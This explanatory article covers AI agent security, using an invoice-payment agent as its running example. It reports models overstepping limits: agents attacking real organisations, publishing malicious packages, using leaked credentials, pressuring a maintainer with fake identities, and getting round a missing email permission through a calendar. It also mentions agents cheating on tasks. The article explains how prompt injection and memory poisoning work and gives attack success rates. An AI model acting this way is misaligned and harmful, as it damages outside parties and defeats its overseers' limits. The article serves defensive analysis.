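# Treating an AI agent as a protected object or as an accountable actor

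## Two ways to model an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it choose and take actions through tools, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages, running code or moving money. Companies use agents for jobs that used to need a person at a keyboard, and give them the passwords, data and spending power to do those jobs. Before a security team can control an agent, it has to decide how to model it, and computer security has two long-established ways to do so. The team can treat the agent as an asset to defend, like a database or server, because an attacker may steal it, corrupt it or take it over. Alternatively, the team can treat it as an actor, like an employee, because its actions need permission and somebody may later have to answer for them.

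A security team can list an AI agent as a protected object, which is something to defend, or as an accountable actor, which is a party that acts. This choice affects which threats the team looks for, whose permissions the agent uses, what the team must be able to prove from the logs, and who pays when money goes to the wrong place. Protection here means defending a system; whether an AI has interests of its own that deserve protection is a separate question.

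### The parts of an agent

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the mailbox where invoices arrive, compares each invoice with a list of bills that a finance manager has approved, and pays the ones that match.

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. It can interpret an invoice and choose the next step, but it cannot pay anyone by itself. To do that, it needs a harness, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. When the model outputs a payment request, the harness sends it to the payment service. Tools are the functions available to the model, such as reading a message, looking up a bill or making a payment. Memory is whatever the harness keeps from one step or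 task to the next, such as a note that a supplier has changed banks. Credentials are the keys and tokens that give the agent access to the mailbox and the payment service.

Different companies often run these parts. The model may run on its provider's servers while the harness runs on a machine belonging to the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. In other cases the provider runs both. A harness does not isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. OpenAI points out that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. So "the agent" has no obvious boundary, which complicates any attempt to defend it or blame it.

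Companies have used software to pay bills for decades, but an AI agent differs from that software in how its sequence of steps is determined. Conventional payment software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An employee notices that something looks odd and decides whether to ask. An agent, in OpenAI's comparison, falls between the two. It interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the same difference in program structure. Developers of a conventional distributed system fix in code which component calls which, whereas an agent works out its order of operations while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. The user states a goal, and permission for one way of reaching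 it does not necessarily cover another.

### The access matrix

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which requests a system will carry out. In its vocabulary, which is about fifty years old, a subject is the entity that makes a request, and an object is the thing the request concerns. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged permissions in a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (Lampson's term was "domain"), a column for each object, and in each cell the operations that the subject may perform on the object. The table included programs from the start. Designers first built protection to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, and Lampson observed that every reason for it is just as strong with "program" in place of "user".

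Before the agent arrives, the payments office might look like this:

| | Supplier mailbox | Approved-bills list | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance manager** | read | read, write | |
| **Accounts clerk** | read | read | pay |

The manager can approve a bill and the clerk can pay it, but neither can do both. An empty cell means no rights.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formally defined the table in *Protection in Operating Systems*. In their notation, three things describe the system at any moment: *S*, the subjects that exist; *O*, the objects that exist; and *P*, the table itself. The cell *P*[*s*, *o*] lists the rights that subject *s* holds over object *o*. Here *P*[clerk, payment service] = {pay}. Each row lists everything one subject can do, and each column lists every subject that can do something to one object. Much of the disagreement about AI agents concerns which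 of these lists someone has written out.

The entries also change. Under Lampson's rules, a subject with the "owner" right over an object can give other subjects rights to it, and a subject with "control" over another subject can remove rights from that subject's row. A right may also carry a copy flag, which lets its holder pass it on. Lampson wanted the flag so that a half-debugged subordinate program could be kept from giving access away. Harrison and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can determine, for every protection system, whether a subject could ever acquire a particular right, given the rules and the current table. They did find an algorithm for a restricted class of systems, but admitted that the class was not very realistic. A table that looks right today is therefore weak evidence of what rights an agent may hold next month, unless the rules for changing it are simple.

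### The reference monitor

A reference monitor enforces the table of permissions. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to write programs, so the monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

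Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that checks each access. It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter it doesn't need to defeat it. It must run on every access, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has reason to believe it works. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of these requirements. The hardware kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system as a whole didn't qualify as the mechanism either, since it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and testers had already broken into it several times.

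The instruction "pay only approved bills", given to the agent as text, fails the same standard. The model that is supposed to obey it also reads text from strangers, nothing forces each payment to be checked against it, and nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. The rule has to be enforced outside the model, for instance by code at the payment service that refuses any bill not on the approved list. OpenAI likewise advises that instructions may guide an agent's behaviour, but that containment comes from independent controls placed as close as possible to the effect they limit.

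Anderson noted that the reference monitor depends on positive identification of every user at all times. If two parties share one identity, the monitor cannot tell them apart. Because it decides by comparing requests with a table, it allows a foolish payment that the table permits.

### The agent's row and the agent's column

In the office example above, the rows are people and the columns are things, but the theory doesn't require this. Lampson remarked in passing that "domains are objects", and in Lampson's sample matrix one domain has control over another. Graham and Denning's 1972 matrix, which Anderson reprinted, has columns headed "Other Subjects" beside those for files and devices. Harrison and colleagues defined the set of subjects, *S*, as a subset of the set of objects, *O*, so every subject is also an object. They also treated files as a special kind of subject to model Unix file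 permissions, and saw no logical reason not to.

Subject and object are roles in a request, and one program can play both at once. Lampson's example is the debugger, which helps a programmer find faults in another program. The debugger needs all the access that the other program has, and it must also protect its own data from that program's malfunctions.

The invoice agent is in the same position. With the agent added, along with an administrator and a supplier, the matrix grows to this:

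| | Supplier mailbox | Approved-bills list | Payment service | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance manager** | read | read, write | | assign task, stop |
| **Accounts clerk** | read | read | pay | assign task |
| **Administrator** | | | | configure, stop |
| **Supplier** | send | | | |
| **Invoice agent** | read | read | pay | write memory |

The agent's row shows what it can do, and its column shows who can act on it. A careful designer would split that column into several, because different people should hold the powers to swap the model, edit the instructions, add a tool, write to memory and copy the credential. The bottom right cell gives the agent a right over itself. Harrison and colleagues allow such entries, but this one needs scrutiny because an agent that writes its own memory can carry a mistake into later payments.

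The supplier's cell in the agent's column is correctly empty, because no supplier may give the agent orders. But this is misleading, because the agent reads the mailbox, so a supplier's words end up in the model's input, where planted instructions may steer it (an attack known as prompt injection). The matrix contains this path as separate entries, which let the supplier send to the mailbox, the agent read the mailbox, and the agent pay. Harrison and colleagues modelled a related case, in which one subject reads a file through a second subject that has the right to read it. In their version the first subject needs an explicit right over the second, whereas a supplier with an email account needs no such right over the agent.

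Modeling an AI agent as a protected object starts from its column in the access matrix. The agent is an asset, and the work is to defend its secrecy (nobody copies its keys or instructions), its integrity (nobody alters its model, harness or memory) and its availability (it runs when the company needs it). Modeling the agent as an accountable actor starts from its row. The agent is an identified source of actions, each of which needs authorization, and investigators can later trace and judge those actions. The two models are compatible, and a design is incomplete unless it covers both the whole row and the whole column.

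In practice, people start with one model and develop the other less fully. Zhou and Zhang start with the agent as an actor. They define authority as the scope of resources an entity may access and effects it may produce, and a task grant as a part of the user's authority that passes to the agent under stated conditions. Their examples of protected resources include source documents, derived drafts, credentials and operations on external services, but not the agent itself. That emphasis is natural for a survey of what agents may do, but a team that used the list as its inventory would protect the agent's credentials and overlook its memory. A team that starts with the agent as a protected object can harden the server, encrypt the instructions and vet the model, yet never ask whether an uncompromised agent should be able to pay a particular bill. OpenAI recommends that threat modellers treat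 an agent as an actor within the enterprise, and not merely as a service that sends requests to a model.

### The agent as an extension of its user

A third common practice is to give the agent the clerk's login, which avoids the choice. The agent then has no row of its own, and usually no column either, because the records show only the clerk.

The practice has a precedent in early computer security work. Anderson described the GCOS III supervisor, when working for a user's program, as "in effect an extension of that user". In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) made this a requirement: a program running on a user's behalf, including the operating system, may make only the references authorized for that user, whether or not the user wrote the program.

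In 1972 that rule reduced the operating system's access from all of memory to what one user could reach. Applied to the invoice agent, the same rule tends to give the agent more access than it needs. The agent needs one mailbox, one list and one kind of payment, but the clerk's login also lets it open everything else the clerk can, even though the clerk chose only the goal and the agent chose the steps. Because the two share one identity, the monitor cannot block the agent from doing anything it would allow the clerk to do, and the payment log cannot show which of them paid.

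Security engineers call it impersonation when an agent uses a clerk's login, as opposed to delegation, in which the agent's identity and the clerk's both stay visible. Impersonation needs no new accounts, and it guarantees that the agent can never do more than the clerk could, which is better than running it under an administrator's account. OpenAI still advises against it, saying that agents need distinct identities and that companies must not treat those identities as interchangeable with their employees'.

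### "Principal" and "accountable"

Two words cause trouble in nearly every discussion of the accountable actor, because computer security and the law use them differently.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorizations. An invoice agent with its own permissions is a principal in this sense. In agency law and economics, the principal is the party for whom an agent acts, so the company is the principal and the invoice agent is its agent. Writers on AI agents use both senses, sometimes in the same document. OpenAI calls the agent a "non-human principal" but also says logs should record the "initiating principal", meaning whoever set the task. Zhou and Zhang count agents among the principals and also write of the principal that an agent represents. Readers can usually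 tell which sense is meant from context, but "the principal authorized the payment" might refer to the software or the company, and the difference would matter in a lawsuit. Two longer terms avoid this ambiguity. A security principal is an entity that a system can authenticate and grant permissions to. The represented party is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

"Accountable" is harder, because its senses overlap. For Saltzer and Schroeder, a principal is "the unit of accountability", which means roughly the entity to which an action is traced. Their glossary includes the protection group, a principal that several individuals may use, so an investigator can trace an action to the accountable unit without learning which person was responsible. In law and in ordinary speech, being accountable means having to explain oneself and bear the consequences. OpenAI uses the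 word in both senses. In its account of access decisions, accountability "preserves the evidence needed to investigate or revoke access"; in its closing advice, the company that deploys an agent must stay accountable for the outcome.

An agent is fairly easy to make traceable. It needs its own identity and a log that nobody can edit without being detected. People disagree about whether an agent can bear consequences, and calling it an accountable actor does not settle that question. The term means only that investigators can trace the agent's actions to it and judge them. A manager who hears "the agent is accountable" may wrongly conclude that nobody else is accountable.

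### One wrong payment

Suppose the invoice agent pays $40,000 into a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. A team that thinks of the agent as a protected object will ask who compromised it. Somebody may have planted instructions in an invoice, copied the agent's credential or altered its memory. But the agent may also have misread a notice about new bank details without anyone interfering, and the team's list of threats may not have included that possibility.

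A team that thinks of the agent as an actor will ask what allowed the payment, and whether the agent used the clerk's permissions or its own. It will also ask whether narrower permissions would have stopped the payment, or a rule that a person must confirm every change of bank account, and whether that person would still be reading the requests by the fiftieth of the day.

When the auditors arrive, can they tell from the log which agent acted, on what task and for whom, or does it hold only the clerk's name and a time? If the bank cannot recover the money, does the loss fall on the company, the clerk, the firm that built the harness or the model provider? Would it mean anything to assign part of the loss to the agent?

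## Attacks on the agent

A team that treats the invoice agent as a protected object starts by listing each part that an attacker might want and what could go wrong if that part leaked, changed or stopped working.

| Asset | Loss of secrecy | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** (the numbers that training produced) | A thief copies the model | A supplier or insider plants a hidden behaviour | The provider's servers go down |
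| **Instructions** | An outsider learns which invoices escape review | Somebody deletes the rule about approved bills | A faulty update wipes them |
| **Memory** | Suppliers' bank details leak | A false note sends later payments to the wrong account | Junk entries crowd out useful ones |
| **Credentials** | A thief copies the payment token and pays directly | Somebody swaps in a token with wider permissions | The token expires and payments stop |
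| **Tool connections** | An eavesdropper reads the traffic | A tampered tool returns false bills | The payment service stops answering |

A company that rents its model never holds the weights, so it mostly has to trust the provider to handle the first row. The company is at least partly responsible for the other rows.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts attackers by how close they can get to the agent. An external attacker can only leave text or data where the agent will find it. A user-level attacker controls some of what goes into the agent's input box, and an internal attacker can reach the model or its memory. The internal attacker could do the most damage, but the survey rates the external attacker as highly realistic. In the payments office, an external attacker could be anyone who has the accounts department's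 email address.

### STRIDE and the invoice agent

An inventory shows what the company could lose, but not how. Many security teams use STRIDE to work that out. It is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, named for the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | What fails | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoofing** | Authentication | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles a supplier's, or uses a stolen token to pose as the agent |
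| **Tampering** | Integrity | Somebody edits the agent's instructions or plants a false bank account in its memory |
| **Repudiation** | Proof of who acted | The clerk denies having assigned a payment, and the log holds only the clerk's login |
| **Information disclosure** | Secrecy | The agent emails the supplier list to an outsider |
| **Denial of service** | Availability | A flood of enormous attachments uses up the month's budget for model calls |
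| **Elevation of privilege** | Authorization | A supplier who may only send mail gets the agent to make a payment |

A team without the checklist is most likely to miss repudiation. Kim and colleagues group their seven risks around secrecy, integrity and availability, and none of them involves proving who did what.

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, which hides how many threats to an agent share a cause. One hostile invoice could tamper with the agent's memory, extract the supplier list and trigger a payment. A team that buys a separate control for each STRIDE category may never examine the mailbox where the invoice arrived. Kim and colleagues list six routes of attack, from planted text to a poisoned model, and conclude that all six can end with the agent following the wrong instructions.

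### How the attacks work

In indirect prompt injection, an outside attacker plants text meant for the agent in an email, document or web page that the agent is likely to read. When the agent opens it during an ordinary task, the harness combines the text with the developer's instructions and the clerk's request and passes everything to the model as one input. If the model treats the planted text as an instruction, it outputs a tool call that serves the attacker. The harness runs that call with the agent's credentials, so the payment service receives a valid request from a legitimate client.

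At this point, the attacker has corrupted only the text the model reads during a single run. The weights, stored instructions, memory and credentials are unchanged, so an integrity check on every asset in the inventory would find nothing wrong. To address this, Kim and colleagues add a fourth goal, contextual security, to the three traditional security goals. It requires that the material shaping the agent's decisions fit the user's task. They concede that it is hard to define in advance which material fits an open-ended task.

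EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that the threat extends beyond laboratories. Kim and colleagues describe how a malicious document arrived by email, the assistant retrieved it along with other company material, and private data went to the attacker's server. The user did not have to click on anything.

An attacker can also mislead an agent with false data, without giving it any instructions. The survey treats this as a separate route, and its examples include attacker-supplied financial details. In an old form of invoice fraud, a letter falsely announces a supplier's new bank account. A filter that looks for hidden commands will let the letter through because it contains none.

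Memory poisoning can affect an agent weeks after the attack. The attacker first gets a false entry into the agent's memory, either by writing it there directly or through a document that leads the agent to save a false "fact", such as a supplier's change of bank. Agents often retrieve memories by similarity of meaning, so when a clerk later gives the agent a bill from that supplier, the false entry comes back as a close match, and the model receives it as existing knowledge. If the entry came from an email, deleting the email at this stage does not remove the entry, and the clerk may never have seen the email.

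A compromised tool can do harm through its description or its code. The harness shows the model each tool's name and description so that the model can choose among them, and an attacker who edits a description can plant instructions there. An attacker who edits the code does not need the model to follow planted instructions. For example, a tampered lookup tool could report that a fraudulent bill is on the approved list, and only a payment service that checks the list independently would detect the false report.

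The damage a bad tool can do depends on where it runs. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which the AI search company Perplexity submitted to the US government, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the same process as its gateway, which handles sessions and message routing, so they inherit all the gateway's privileges.

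### No boundary between instructions and data

All this would matter less if a model could reliably distinguish its instructions from the other text it reads. Li and colleagues describe this as one of a long series of similar problems in computing. Modern computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so a badly written program can execute data supplied by a stranger. Designers of operating systems, browsers and phones have repeatedly had to restore a barrier between the two. In an agent, the prompt serves as the program, and text the agent encounters while working can become part of the prompt.

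In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warned security professionals against likening the two attacks, as many of them were doing. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of SQL into a form, the site pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

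A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to read. Developers can label the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight, or run a detector over it. David C objects that each of these methods imposes a distinction on a technology that does not have one. They make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out, so the NCSC expects no complete fix.

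Because this argument is about how current models work, David C says only that there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come. Somebody might build a model with separate channels for instructions and data. But this would not fully solve the problem, because an agent has to let what it reads affect what it does. A database can store a customer's name without acting on it, whereas the invoice agent takes the payee and the amount from the invoice. OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

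David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly with ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and to be wary of any product that promises to stop injection. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for the job.

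### How often attacks succeed

In January 2025, the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, one of the early official measurements of agent hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters planted text that directs it to a malicious one. A hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models, and the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government testers then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%.

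CAISI also repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks evidently fail for reasons that repetition doesn't overcome. Still, an attacker who can email invoices for free can try many times. The model tested is long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a reason to be wary of any test that uses only known attacks.

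Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, extended that warning to published defences. They attacked twelve, ten of them aimed wholly or partly at prompt injection, with methods that adapt to each defence. In one method, an adaptive search, a language model suggested variations on an attack, and a program kept the most promising and repeated the process. Two of the defences rely on wording, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

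Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

The result has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the resources needed to break a defence, and they accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks. More importantly, all twelve defences depend on a neural network responding correctly to hostile text. The study did not test defences that work without one, such as a payment service that refuses any bill not on an approved list. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, argues that the defences which survive adaptive attack tend to use facts an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

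In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest that tested models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that 8,648 succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one of these, the attacker had to plant text in a marketing email that would make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

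At least one attack succeeded against every model. Across all attempts, including beginners', success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a steady pace against every model, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas. However, the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to discover both. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks which beat the sturdier models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

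The newest figures are lower for the best models, and they vary greatly with the test. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. The security company PromptArmor measured a 10.0% success rate for the same model. Its *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks modelled on real incidents.

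| Model | Attacks that succeeded in FrontierBreach | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in high numbers. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap too much to rank the two models. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough that a company that picks its model carelessly could be many times more exposed.

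In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for the model, which failed against 2.87% of the test's attacks, or about one in 35. If a fraudster's invoices were as effective as those attacks, a hundred of them would hijack the agent about three times. No bank would accept a parameterised query that failed that often. Progress since early 2025 has made hijacking rarer, but it hasn't given companies the kind of guarantee they get from a parameterised query.

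### The case for starting with an attacker

Despite these failures, the protected-object model has considerable value because it makes a team name an adversary. Describing the adversary as "a supplier who can send email but has no login" specifies what the attacker can reach and which controls lie in the way, whereas "the agent might do something bad" gives an engineer nothing to work on. Li and colleagues consider the possible adversaries in this way: people who write what the agent reads, firms that supply its components, network eavesdroppers, insiders, and anyone with access to the user's device.

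It also lets companies reuse security practices they already know, without first solving prompt injection. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that organisations are already applying least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs, and zero trust, which grants nothing merely because a request comes from inside the network. Companies can also reuse monitoring. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

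Above all, outsiders can test its claims. Nasr and colleagues could refute the published defences because their inventors had given figures for how well they worked. Gray Swan's contest has become a recurring event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a public bounty for injections against agent harnesses in commercial use. More testing can fill the gaps that remain. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), few researchers have tested defences for web-browsing agents against attackers who adapt, and VentureBeat found early in 2026 that only one of three big developers published success rates for repeated attempts.

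The weakness of this threat model is that it covers only harm that an attacker causes, so it treats an agent as safe if nobody has stolen, altered or misled it. CAISI's request for information avoids that assumption by listing the risk from uncompromised models alongside attacks and backdoors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests after a misconfiguration, not an intruder, had connected them to the internet.

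## Harm from an agent nobody has compromised

The invoice agent can lose money even when no criminal interferes with it. A team that models the agent as an actor also plans for this case. For each right in the agent's row of the access matrix, the team considers what would happen if the agent used it badly.

CAISI's January 2026 request for information divides the security risks specific to AI agents into three kinds. In the first, an adversary attacks the model, either by poisoning its training data or by putting hostile text in front of it while it works. In the second, somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model. In the third, nobody has interfered with the model, but its behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. CAISI gives two examples of the third kind: specification gaming, in which the model meets the letter of its task but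 defeats the purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives, meaning goals that people did not intend it to have.

Attacks and backdoors suit the protected-object model, because both involve an adversary. An uncompromised model does not.

### The missing category

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, argued in its March response to the request that US security guidance has no category for this kind of harm. It gave three hypothetical cases.

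In one example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either. If the mailbox holds 900 emails from last month and 300 from that person, with 40 in both groups, the user expects to lose 40 messages but loses 1,160 (900 + 300 − 40). The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, so this is hard to call a bug.

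In another case, an agent without email access needs to send someone a message. It edits the description of a calendar invitation for a one-on-one meeting, and the other person receives the text. In the access matrix, the agent's cell for email is empty and its cell for the calendar includes "write". The agent uses only a right it has, but produces the effect the empty cell was meant to prevent.

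In the last case, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read each document, and the matrix doesn't cover what they reveal in combination.

Anthropic compared these cases with the standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, which comes from a federal statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, uses this definition in its guide to incident response. The definition centres on events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". But the user granted access to the calendar, so the agent arguably had authority, and no salary document reached a program that lacked permission to read it. The guide's seven examples of incidents all begin "an attacker".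 Its advice on detection concentrates on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and odd network traffic, but an agent that stays within its permissions and uses its own credentials may produce none of these signs.

Anthropic found similar limits on scope in other NIST documents. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and its guidance on misuse excludes accidents. The 2024 draft of its generative AI profile listed misalignment and badly specified goals as risks, but the final version dropped them. Anthropic thinks each choice was reasonable by itself, but that together they leave out the agent as a source of harm.

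The argument is somewhat overstated. The statute also counts violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies as incidents. A company could ban passing messages through the calendar, and the workaround would then qualify, but the company would have to anticipate it. Anthropic also sells agents, and describing a failure as one in which "nothing malfunctioned" favours the firm that made the product. Still, the gap is real, and CAISI's wording doesn't quite close it. CAISI describes the risk from uncompromised models as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but none of those terms easily covers an agent that pays a supplier twice.

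*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest of more than 80 responses to the request, reports that Microsoft, like Anthropic, found the existing incident definitions a poor fit for an authorized agent that causes harm. Microsoft still joined the many respondents who wanted NIST to extend its current frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents. In May, NIST published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which describes widespread agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

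### Agents that left their tests

By September, Anthropic had real cases to examine. The four incidents in its assessment all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer system. The prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Three models attacked real systems while trying to solve an exercise, though nobody had hijacked them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they were all run by security companies that scan new packages. The model then used leaked credentials from one of these companies to enter its live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's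 fictional target. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

After finding the fourth incident late, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. About 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and a closer review of those found nothing else as severe. This is limited evidence that such incidents are rare, because few of those runs can have put a model in the same position, with a hacking task and an open internet connection.

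The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' safety filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and learned of the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

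### Replaying the incidents

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude appeared to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after experiments in which researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen step, changed what the model had just read, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

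The researchers also inserted a user message reminding the model which systems were in scope. When the reminder was the most recent message, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. This is discouraging for a company that relies on a sentence in the prompt, since an invoice agent can easily take 50 turns after receiving its instructions.

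When a transcript grows too long for a model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary. For AISI's replays, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack on the software project and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told the model not to attack reduced the number of runs with an attack to three in 25, so even an explicit prohibition was not fully reliable.

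Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether the behaviour went beyond one incident and one model.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
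| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in its context window in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate may be too low. GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm.

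Anthropic's simulation gave much higher figures for two of the same models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so roughly 80% of the time. Both laboratories found Mythos 5 the worst, but a rate of 30% in one simulation and 1% or less in another is weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to hack anything.

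### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection contest, has measured how agents behave in tasks closer to office work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

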